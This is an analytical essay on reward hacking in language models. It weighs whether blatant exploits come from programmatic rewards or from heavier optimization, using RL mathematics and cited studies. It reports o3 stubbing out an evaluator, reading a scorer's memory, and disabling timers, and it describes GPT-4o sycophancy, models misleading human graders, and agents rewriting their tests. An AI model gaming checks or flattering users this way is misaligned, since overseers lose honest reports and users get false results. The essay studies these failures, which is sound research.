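# Does soft versus hard reward gaming depend on the type of reward signal or on how strongly it is optimized?

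## Soft gaming, hard gaming and the two explanations

Reward gaming, which most papers call reward hacking, happens when a system in training learns to raise its score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this in two ways. Some drift toward features that their grader over-rewards, such as length or flattery. Others find a specific flaw in the grading and get full marks for wrong or missing work. Researchers mostly reported the drift in chatbots that learned from human preferences, and the flaw-finding in later "reasoning" models that learned from automatic checks of maths and code. Automatic checks may be what leads to exploits, but the developers who adopted them also began to train much harder, and harder training might lead models to find exploits under any kind of grading.

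### How a language model learns from a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then refine it, in part by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each complete response sampled from it a rollout.

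How big a push each rollout gets depends on the algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If the $G$ rollouts in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

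and the update favours rollouts whose advantage is positive. DeepSeek used groups of 16. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and one rollout in the 16 passes. Its advantage is about +3.9, against about −0.26 for each of the others, so a rare success gets a strong push. The formula makes no distinction between a correct answer and a trick that the check happens to accept. And if nothing in the group passes, all the rewards are equal and there is nothing to learn from. That is why exploration, the range of different responses the policy tries, matters so much here: training can only reinforce an exploit that some rollout has stumbled on.

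In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a preference model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of the outcome. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, received rewards for final answers to maths problems that matched the known answer and for code that passed test cases, plus a separate reward for responses in the right format.

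A reward signal is programmatic if it comes from written rules or executed code, and learned if it comes from a trained model. Learned signals include preference models, language models asked to act as judges, and models trained to recognise correct answers. A verifier is any component, programmatic or learned, that decides whether a response counts as correct.

Whatever its source, the reward that training raises is a proxy for the designers' true objective, such as useful advice or a working program. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert explains that the approximation has two layers under RLHF, with the choices of paid raters standing in for what later users will want and the preference model standing in for the raters. Programmatic checks also have gaps, since unit tests (short programs that check code on chosen inputs) leave other inputs untried, and an answer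 check ignores how the model got there. If training optimizes any such proxy for long enough, the true objective tends to improve for a while, then decline while the proxy keeps rising. Lambert separates this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. A model that over-optimizes gets better at earning the proxy reward, including on new prompts.

When the verifier gives a yes or no, the damage is easy to count. An accepted error is a response that passes the verifier but fails the true objective, and the hacked share is the fraction of accepted responses that are accepted errors. In one simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the hacked share started at 0.3 and rose along with the acceptance rate during training.

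Optimization strength is how strongly training pushes the policy toward higher reward. Researchers measure it by the number of updates or rollouts, or by how far the policy has moved from the starting model. They usually express this last measure as a KL divergence, which gives the difference between two output distributions in nats. A developer can also optimize without training by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

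### A flattering chatbot and a tampered test

Soft gaming is a gradual shift toward features that a grader over-rewards, while the answer still attempts the task. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In an exchange that Lambert reproduces, a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model treated this as a powerful step. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began to withdraw the update the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

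In a fuller post-mortem a few days later, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes together had weakened the primary reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial individually. The standard evaluations also looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no run without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is a guess. The type of failure is clearer, since the model still answered questions but the reward had skewed how it answered them.

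Hard gaming means exploiting a specific flaw to earn full reward without doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), most of them from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. On a programming-contest problem, o3 wrote a trivial program and replaced the function that evaluates solutions with a stub that always reports success. On another task, o3 was asked to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Its code searched the running scorer's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step the timer depended on, so the routine seemed to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this last plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

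METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. These were evaluations, so the scores were not used to train o3. METR infers that o3 had learned to cheat in training environments that resembled these tests. That seems likely, but it means the most famous evidence of hard gaming does not directly show the training that produced it. Reward hacking has remained a problem since then. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026), a coding benchmark, terminates the agent's processes before computing the reward and grades some tasks on altered tests whose expected outputs the agent has never seen.

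Soft and hard gaming are the ends of a range. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), divides that range into four levels, from surface features such as verbosity and flattery, through fabricated reasoning and manipulation of the judge, to rewriting the tests. They hypothesize that models move up these levels as optimization pressure and capability grow, but they did not measure this progression.

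An experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, falls somewhere between soft and hard gaming. They trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest unit tests for each problem, because their human evaluators tended to check about that much. The true objective was to pass all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. Training barely improved correctness, but student programmers with ten minutes per program approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than before and accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The model had learned to write partly incorrect code that passes simple tests and is harder to read. Such a program still attempts the task, as in soft gaming, but it also earns the full reward by exploiting incomplete tests, as in hard gaming.

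### Two causal claims and a confound

According to the signal explanation, programmatic signals are inherently easier to exploit. If so, replacing a learned signal with a programmatic one should increase hard gaming, even with the same model and the same amount of training. According to the optimization explanation, reasoning-era training involves stronger optimization and more exploration, which lead to exploits whatever the signal. If so, hard gaming should increase with heavier training even when the signal stays the same. Both explanations could be partly right, and the two factors could interact, for instance if heavy training increased hard gaming much more under a programmatic signal than under a learned one.

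| | Light optimization | Heavy optimization |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned signal** | The familiar RLHF chatbots: mostly soft gaming | If the signal matters, gaming stays soft. If optimization matters, hard gaming appears. |
| **Programmatic signal** | If the signal matters, hard gaming appears early. If optimization matters, it stays rare. | The familiar reasoning models: conspicuous hard gaming |

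Almost all the familiar evidence is in the top-left and bottom-right cells, where both explanations fit equally well. Only evidence from the top-right and bottom-left cells can decide between them. Wen and colleagues' programming run belongs in the bottom-left cell because it used a programmatic reward in an ordinary RLHF-style training set-up, and its result was the borderline one. In the same paper, they trained another model to answer questions under learned rewards. It learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and under one of those rewards people accepted its wrong answers 24.1 percentage points more often. The two types of signal produced rather similar misbehaviour, but the comparison is loose because the tasks and starting models also differed.

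The cells are empty because the type of reward affects how long developers train on it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) that RLHF had been a relatively thin, short stage of training, and that RLVR's "non-gameable" rewards allowed developers to optimize for much longer. DeepSeek also trained for longer on rule-based rewards than on a learned one. R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, about 5.3 million rollouts. For the final stage of R1, the follow-up model, DeepSeek ran 1,700 steps and used the learned preference reward only for the last 400, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. The team had seen the learned reward rise while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse.

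So developers optimized learned signals only lightly because they thought those signals were more exploitable, which is the opposite of the signal explanation. The two views may be about different things, since a learned reward could easily stop tracking what developers want and still offer few clean, complete exploits of the sort METR catalogued. But because learned signals were optimized only lightly, the scarcity of hard gaming under RLHF is weak evidence of what would happen under heavy training.

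Studies also disagree about the effect of heavier training under programmatic signals. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) groups earlier RLVR studies by their conflicting findings. In some, verifier errors did little lasting harm, or the trained model's wrong programs were ones the starting model already wrote. In others, reinforcement learning amplified a small amount of existing hacking.

Other things changed in the same years, and any of them could produce hard gaming without either factor. Models became more capable, and spotting a bug in a scorer takes skill. They also gained tools. A chatbot that only writes text has no file to edit, whereas a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code in a loop, may work on the same machine as its own tests. Tasks also grew longer, which gave models more chances to look for a shortcut. According to *2025*, Willison's (2025) review of the year in language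 models, the best models of 2024 managed software tasks that take a person under half an hour, while those of 2025 managed tasks of several hours. The subject matter also differs between the two familiar cells, because developers had applied RLVR mainly to maths and code, according to *The State Of LLMs 2025*.

These extra factors appear to have a large effect in METR's results. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. The model was the same, so neither the training signal nor the amount of training can explain the difference. METR's first guess was that the gap arose because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, though it allowed that harder tasks or different supporting software might be the cause.

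Soft gaming continued after reasoning models arrived, so heavy training does not turn every flawed reward into a hard exploit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the GPT-5 series' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That reward scored responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The habit then spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the personality.

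### Lambert's three eras

Nathan Lambert's *OpenAI's o3*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2025, weeks before METR's report, divides over-optimization into three eras. In the first, when reinforcement learning was mainly used to control simulated bodies and game characters, he attributes the problem to brittle environments and unrealistic tasks. His example is a simulated half-cheetah that was supposed to learn to run but cartwheeled instead because that maximized its forward speed. In the RLHF era, he blames bad reward functions. He says over-optimization in the RLVR era makes models "super effective and even weirder", but doesn't name a cause.

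Lambert's recollection of the RLHF era fits badly with the pairing of learned signals and soft gaming. Lambert recalls that over-optimized RLHF left models repeating random tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) and gibberish, and in *Lecture 9* gives the example of "Javascript" repeated over and over. The textbook chapter explains that rare tokens can raise the score through quirks in the reward model. Such output is no longer an attempt at the task. If it earned a high reward, it was hard gaming under a learned signal, caused by optimizing too strongly, and it belongs in the top-right cell. Lambert gives no rates or training lengths, so this is a practitioner's recollection, not a measurement.

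Lambert's definition of over-optimization allows both explanations. He writes that it happens when the optimizer is "stronger than the environment or reward function" that it learns from. A developer can therefore cause it by weakening the reward or by strengthening the optimizer, and a signal that was safe in a short run may fail in a long one. We can't tell from this definition whether o3's reward was too weak or its optimizer too strong. Lambert also suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on a high volume of verdicts from language-model judges, alongside its checks of maths and code. If so, o3, the standard example of hard gaming under programmatic rewards, was also trained heavily on learned rewards.

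## The signal explanation: why a programmatic check might be easier to exploit

The case for the signal explanation begins with how easily the proxy that a programmatic check measures can differ from the goal. Many developers would still expect programmatic checks to be harder to exploit than learned reward models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, argues that nobody can flatter a program that checks whether tests pass, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors the policy can exploit. But the book says programmatic checks are hard to game only "when the proxy equals the goal".

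### From a partial check to a full reward

A programmatic check usually covers only part of the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and Guang Lin, includes a toy example. A language model must follow a table of rules to convert six digits into a string of twelve, each a 1 or a 2. The verifier checks only the last two digits, so it accepts 1,024 different strings, of which 1,023 are wrong.

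Realistic checks have subtler gaps. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied plausible bugs in checks of maths answers, code and tool calls (structured commands to other software). The bugs made the checks accept whole families of related wrong responses, and both automated search and a simple form of reinforcement learning found them. Such families are worse than isolated errors because a policy that has learned one response in a family can probably produce the others.

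A pass-or-fail check also has only two scores, so an exploit that passes gets the same reward as an honest solution, often for less work. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed proxy may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If a test accepts a hard-coded answer once, it will accept that answer every time, so training reinforces the trick whenever it appears.

In coding tasks, the model may be able to change the check itself, as o3 did with its stub. It has no obvious way to tamper like this with a preference model that only scores finished text.

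A preference model usually returns a graded score, and that changes what pays. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score $J$ from a language-model judge as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reward the response deserves, $B$ combines the judge's biases toward features such as length and flattery, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A response can increase $B$ by being slightly longer or more agreeable while remaining a real answer.

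GRPO can strongly reinforce such small gains because it divides by the spread of rewards within a group. Suppose 16 rollouts are equally good, but eight flatter the user and score 0.71 while the other eight score 0.70. The flattering ones get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, as if half the group had passed a test and half had failed. A pass-or-fail check that accepted all 16 would give each an advantage of zero, so flattery would not be rewarded. On this argument, a graded score should produce drift and a pass-or-fail check should produce exploits, which is the familiar pattern.

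### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin turn the pass-or-fail half of this argument into mathematics. They sort responses into correct responses $G$, accepted errors $H$ (for "hacks") and rejected responses $N$. $H$ is broader than hard gaming, since it includes ordinary mistakes that happen to pass. If the policy produces the groups with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$, the acceptance probability $p$ and the hacked share $q$ are

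$$p = p_G + p_H, \qquad q = \frac{p_H}{p}$$

Training raises $p$, but the designers want to raise $p_G$, which equals $p(1-q)$. Suppose 70% of responses pass and the hacked share is 0.3, so that 49% of responses are correct. If training raises acceptance to 80% and the hacked share to 0.35, correctness still improves, to 52%. If the hacked share reaches 0.45 instead, correctness falls to 44%, although the reward has gone up by just as much. With a dot for the rate of change during training, reward rises while correctness falls whenever

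$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses pass. So a growing hacked share doesn't always make a model worse at the task.

To explain why $q$ grows, the analysis gives each group a vector $\bar s$: the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. It then tracks $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which rises exactly when $q$ does:

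$$\dot z = p(1-p)\,\big(L + q\,\lVert d\rVert^2\big), \quad \text{where } d = \bar s_H-\bar s_G \text{ and } L = d^\top(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)$$

The term $L$ is the correctness-to-hack leakage, a side effect of learning the task. It is positive when the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, a coding model might learn to attend closely to the example tests, which helps it write correct programs but helps it even more to write programs that handle only those examples. Leakage can also be negative, meaning that learning the task moves the policy away from accepted errors.

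The other term, $q\,\lVert d\rVert^2$, is the hack bias. Accepted errors also earn reward, so they pull the update toward themselves in proportion to their share. The term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the vectors stay the same, so gaming can lead to more gaming.

In one of the simulations, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at $4q$, so the two balanced at a hacked share of 0.25. With a starting share of 0.1, reward and correctness both improved. With 0.3, correctness improved for a while and then fell, and with 0.5 it fell from the start. The researchers then kept the same verifier and a starting share of 0.3, and changed only the features of the rejected responses, which altered the leakage. Correctness soon declined with leakage at +1 but kept rising with leakage at −3. This is a problem for any explanation based only on the signal, because the same check with the same share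 of accepted errors can be harmful or harmless, depending on how the policy's parameters link the groups.

Moya, Thornley and Lin also used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on the digit task. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and at least one error before them, so a model that copied the hint would pass the check with a wrong answer. After 20 rounds and only 320 responses, acceptance on test prompts had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The signal explanation predicts this kind of hard gaming under a programmatic check after little training. But the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples that copied the hint, and about 39% of its responses were already accepted errors before reinforcement learning began. The experiment therefore shows how quickly an exploit the model already uses can become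 more frequent, but it is weak evidence about how a model would discover one by itself.

Nobody could have detected the problem from the training logs, because a run in which every accepted response is correct and a run in which most are wrong can produce exactly the same record of prompts, responses and rewards. The analysis proves that no monitor using this record alone can reliably distinguish the two cases.

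Outside information did help in another set of runs, where the researchers audited about a quarter of the accepted responses, 72 per run on average, and used the results to correct each update. Correctness reached 95.2% with the same starting model and number of responses. The audits were as programmatic as the faulty verifier, but they covered the whole task by comparing all twelve digits with the right answer.

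### The same check on easy and hard tasks

A small gap in a check matters more when honest success is rare. Suppose the policy solves a task honestly with probability $s$ and produces an exploit that the check accepts with probability $h$. The exploit's share of accepted responses is

$$\frac{h}{h+s}$$

Suppose $h = 0.001$. On an easy task with $s = 0.2$, the share is 0.001/0.201, or about 0.5%. On a hard task with $s = 0.0001$, it is 0.001/0.0011, or about 91%. The check and $h$ are the same on both tasks, but a developer inspecting accepted responses on the easy task would find only about one exploit in 200, while most of the responses reinforced in training on the hard task would be exploits.

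The share can also decide what happens next. In the simplest model in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the policy has one response in each group and one adjustable number for each response, and the growth formula reduces to

$$\dot z = (1-p)(p_H - p_G)$$

The hacked share grows if accepted errors outnumber correct responses and shrinks otherwise. With the numbers above, it would shrink on the easy task and grow on the hard one. A real network may not follow this rule, because its parameters link responses in more complicated ways.

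GRPO makes hard tasks even riskier because it reinforces rare successes more strongly. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems that it could solve either rarely or often. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. They calculated that an accepted exploit on a hard problem received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy one. The researchers had planted the exploits in the model beforehand, and the two sets of problems differed in source as well as difficulty, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary training. Hard tasks also led to exploits of learned signals, since every verifier in these runs was a language model.

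Developers also gave models harder tasks in the years when RLVR spread, so some of the hard gaming attributed to programmatic checks may have come from task difficulty.

### What "programmatic" bundles together

The formal argument requires only that the verifier give a pass-or-fail verdict, pass some wrong responses, and stay the same throughout training. The reward doesn't have to be computed by code, so a learned judge that answers yes or no also meets these conditions, as long as nobody retrains it during the run. The word "programmatic" usually implies several properties at once, but developers can vary them separately.

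| Property | Typical programmatic check | Typical preference model | Does the formal argument use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary or graded | Binary | Graded | Yes, it assumes a binary reward |
| Deterministic or noisy | Deterministic | Usually deterministic for a given text | Yes, it assumes a fixed verdict for each response |
| Narrow or broad coverage | Narrow: a final answer or selected inputs | Broad but inexact | Only in part: some wrong responses must pass |
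| Writable or sealed environment | Sealed for answer matching, often writable for coding agents | Sealed | No |

A binary check rewards an accepted error as much as a correct response, but that doesn't necessarily make the error easier to find. A graded score may give partial credit for an incomplete exploit, so training can approach the full exploit in small steps, whereas a binary check gives no reward until the exploit works. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trained a model for empathetic conversation with learned rewards, found that converting a reward model's continuous scores into discrete ones delayed reward hacking, the opposite of what one would expect if binary rewards were inherently easier to exploit.

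A graded score also does not guarantee soft gaming. In one experiment from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model graded maths answers from 1 to 5. The policy learned to exploit this judge with excessive brackets and HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy peaked early.

Bias and leakage have counterparts in preference learning. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed a method that trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They separated features that reflect quality from spurious ones such as length. If the preferred responses are longer on average, the first update moves the policy toward length. If length correlates with quality, some of the weight that belongs on quality leaks into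 length. In their simplified model, more data of the same kind fixes neither problem. The policy puts extra weight on a stylistic feature, whereas in the RLVR case it produces more errors that the verifier accepts. A graded or comparative signal may therefore favour soft gaming, but the underlying mechanism is similar.

The two kinds of signal are not sharply divided by determinism, since a preference model normally gives the same text the same score. Much of the noise comes from language-model judges that sample their verdicts, and even that noise may do little to reduce exploitation on hard tasks. If a judge accepted the exploit in the worked example only half the time, the exploit's share of accepted responses on the hard task would fall from 91% to 83%.

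Whether the errors follow a pattern seems to matter more. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added errors to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. The paper then made the checker accept any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by made-up output, and their accuracy collapsed. When it was "Certainly", they began their answers with it and mostly went on to reason correctly, though accuracy stopped improving too soon. The "Certainly" case looks much like soft gaming, and it came from a binary programmatic check.

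Learned judges also make systematic errors; for example, some accept a lone opening brace as a correct maths answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, concludes that a policy can exploit a systematic false acceptance if it can produce whatever triggers the error. The synthesis covers both rule-based checkers and learned verifiers.

Coverage is essential to the argument, because if no wrong response passes, the hacked share stays at zero. The analysis also assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response. This simplification looks reasonable, because accepting wrong responses seems to do more damage than rejecting correct ones. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), damage rose with a measure of verifier error, and the rise was 2.3 times as steep when verifiers were too lenient as when they were too strict.

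Programmatic checks often have narrow coverage, but they don't have to, as the twelve-digit audit shows. Preference models take in the whole response but still miss things. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that these models reward instead of quality.

Letting an agent edit its environment adds no new term to the mathematics, provided that the developer restores the tests before the next rollout. A rollout that rewrites its tests is then one more error that the check accepts. But tampering can make the set of accepted errors very large, because almost any program passes afterwards. This is probably the best reason to expect more blatant gaming from coding agents than from chatbots, but it depends on where the check runs. R1-Zero, for example, could not edit the comparison that graded its maths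 answers. A learned judge could also be open to tampering if the developer left its instructions in a folder that the agent can edit.

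## The optimization explanation: more updates, more samples and looser limits

Training can reinforce an exploit only after some rollout has tried it. Reasoning-era training samples more rollouts, reinforces successes for longer and lets the policy move further from its starting point. Under the optimization explanation, it should therefore find exploits that a short run would miss.

### Four measures that can disagree

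"More optimization" can mean at least four things: moving the policy further from the starting model, updating it more times, sampling more rollouts, or sampling more varied ones. KL divergence measures the distance moved. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained policy,

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the initial policy is the average, over responses the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each response.

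Best-of-n sampling shows how far these measures can separate. It makes no updates at all, yet it moves the output distribution by

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This follows from replacing each response's score with its rank $u$, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the starting model. The rank of the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the average log ratio is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$, this equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The distance therefore grows slowly with $n$: 1,000 samples give 5.9 nats and 60,000 give 10.0.

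The formula assumes that no two responses tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the model has two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1, and the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ gets. Pass-or-fail checks often produce ties, so the formula can badly overstate how far they move a model.

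*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train models against learned rewards and found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n did, both to improve the model and to over-optimize it. The paper concluded that KL should not be used to compare different methods, because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can transform its behaviour. The proxy reward was a better common scale, but it only works when both methods optimize the same reward, so it can't be used to compare a model trained on a preference score with one trained on a pass rate.

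More updates can even reduce the diversity of a model's outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to a policy that repeats one correct answer as to one that keeps every correct answer the base model could produce. Models trained with RLVR often lose diversity, and they sometimes solve fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts per problem. A long training run may therefore explore less at the end than at the start.

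### The price of an exploit

Suppose the starting model produces some exploit with probability $h$. The cheapest way to make the exploit certain, in KL terms, is to discard every other response and scale up the exploiting ones by $1/h$. Each surviving response is then $1/h$ times likelier than before, so the price is

$$\log\frac{1}{h}$$

Making a model always use an exploit takes 6.9 nats of KL divergence from the starting model if the exploit's initial probability is one in a thousand, and 13.8 nats if it is one in a million. The bound that Beirami and colleagues derived for best-of-n approaches the same quantity, $\ln(1/h)$, as $n$ grows, where $h$ is the starting probability of the top-scoring response.

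Soft features require a much smaller change to the model. If half of a model's responses already flatter the user, making all of them do so requires a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the starting model. A run limited to one nat could make that change, but it could raise a one-in-a-million exploit to at most about a tenth of responses. So flattery should tend to appear first under any signal that rewards both.

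These figures are for whole responses. In a reasoning response of 5,000 tokens, 13.8 nats averages less than 0.003 nats per token, which a developer watching the per-token average could easily miss.

Developers often limit drift by subtracting a KL penalty, $\beta$ times the divergence, from the reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of his course on post-training, derives the policy that does best under such a penalty:

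$$\pi_\star(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A modest loosening of the penalty can make a rare exploit dominant. If the model cannot solve a prompt honestly and passing earns a reward of 1, an exploit that began as one in a million responses will account for more than half of them once the penalty coefficient $\beta$ drops below $1/13.8$, or about 0.072. The exploit would make up about 2% of responses at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% at $\beta = 0.05$. Real training recipes apply the penalty in different ways, some of them token by token, so their coefficients aren't directly comparable to this threshold.

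The same formula poses a problem for the optimization explanation. Under a pass-or-fail check, it multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor, whether the response is correct or wrongly accepted. Weakening the penalty therefore raises the acceptance rate but doesn't change the share of accepted responses to that prompt that are exploits. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the best policy becomes the base model restricted to responses that pass. If 1% of the passing responses were exploits at the start, that share stays at 1%. Under a graded score, an exploit that outscores honest answers by $\Delta$ becomes more likely relative to them by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, which grows without limit as the penalty weakens. In this idealized setting, stronger optimization favours exploits more under a graded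 learned signal than under a binary programmatic one, the reverse of the familiar record.

In real training, unlike in the ideal case, updates to one response also change others, which causes leakage and hack bias, and the policy learns only from the responses it samples.

### Finding an exploit and reinforcing it

The chance of sampling an exploit at least once in $N$ rollouts is

$$1 - (1-h)^N$$

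which is about 63% when $N = 1/h$. DeepSeek's runs make a convenient comparison. R1's 400 steps with a preference reward come to about 205,000 rollouts if the batch size stayed at 512, against R1-Zero's 5.3 million under rule-based rewards.

| Starting probability of the exploit | Price of certainty | Chance of sampling it in 205,000 rollouts | Chance of sampling it in 5.3 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
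| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 nats | 87% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 19% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 16.1 nats | 2% | 41% |

The shorter run would miss a one-in-a-million exploit about four times out of five, so finding none during light training is only weak evidence that the signal has no such exploits. The table's figures rest on two assumptions that may not hold: that the exploit works on every prompt, and that its probability stays fixed until a rollout finds it.

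Counting rollouts also understates how much a model searches when each rollout is long. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried over and a planted way to cheat. They often needed several games to discover the cheat, and after using it once they almost always used it again. The models weren't being trained, so this is only an analogy for reinforcement, but it shows that one long rollout can contain several chances to discover a cheat. R1-Zero's rollouts also got longer during training. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a limit of 32,768 tokens per response until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that.

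Sampling an exploit once is usually not enough for it to take hold. Lyu and colleagues define an exploit's exposure as the expected number of times it is rewarded per step, calculated by multiplying the number of rollouts per step by the starting policy's rate of producing the exploit and the judge's rate of accepting it. In one of their runs, a model without planted exploits produced 5 exploit-like responses in 76,800 rollouts, and no exploit took hold. In the main runs where an exploit took hold, it had first been rewarded 234 to 804 times, and the number of steps this took was nearly inversely proportional to its exposure.

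The last column of the table is less alarming by that standard. A one-in-a-million exploit would turn up about five times in 5.3 million rollouts, far short of 234, unless those few rewards quickly made it more common. The number of rewards an exploit needs presumably depends on the model, the learning rate and the group size. Lyu and colleagues measured it for one small model in groups of eight.

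Other evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what the model already does. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for a target behaviour. The ordinary Qwen2-7B base model learned to produce it more than 98% of the time, while a version that started with almost no probability of producing it failed completely. Partial credit helped a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, which reached 48.8% with it and only 10.0% with a sparse reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final outcome is rewarded, any post-training method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model. Exploits of a check should be hard to learn for the same reason if the base model almost never produces them.

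For exploits within reach, the training recipe strongly affects how soon hacking starts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems with deliberate loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. From the same starting policy, changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts per prompt could shift the onset substantially. More rollouts per prompt could make it earlier, as the discovery formula predicts, though those runs also used more rollouts per update. Presenting easy problems first also tended to speed up hacking, perhaps because more of the hard problems, where honest success is rare, then came late in training.

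The starting rate of hacking did not by itself determine when the onset came, and some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. In one environment, code could pass by satisfying only the example tests. Ordinary faulty programs were fairly common among the passing responses at first, and blatant hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding eventually dominated, but a developer who inspected early rollouts would have seen far more ordinary bugs.

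### What changed in the recipes

Reasoning-era training uses more computation than the preference stages it was added to. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's training. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, another chapter of his textbook, reports that the final training run for the Allen Institute's open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs, or almost 148,000 GPU-hours. He adds that RLVR can go over the same few data points hundreds or thousands of times, whereas instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, makes one or two passes. The number of passes varies a lot between recipes, and R1-Zero's training went over each question only about 1.6 times.

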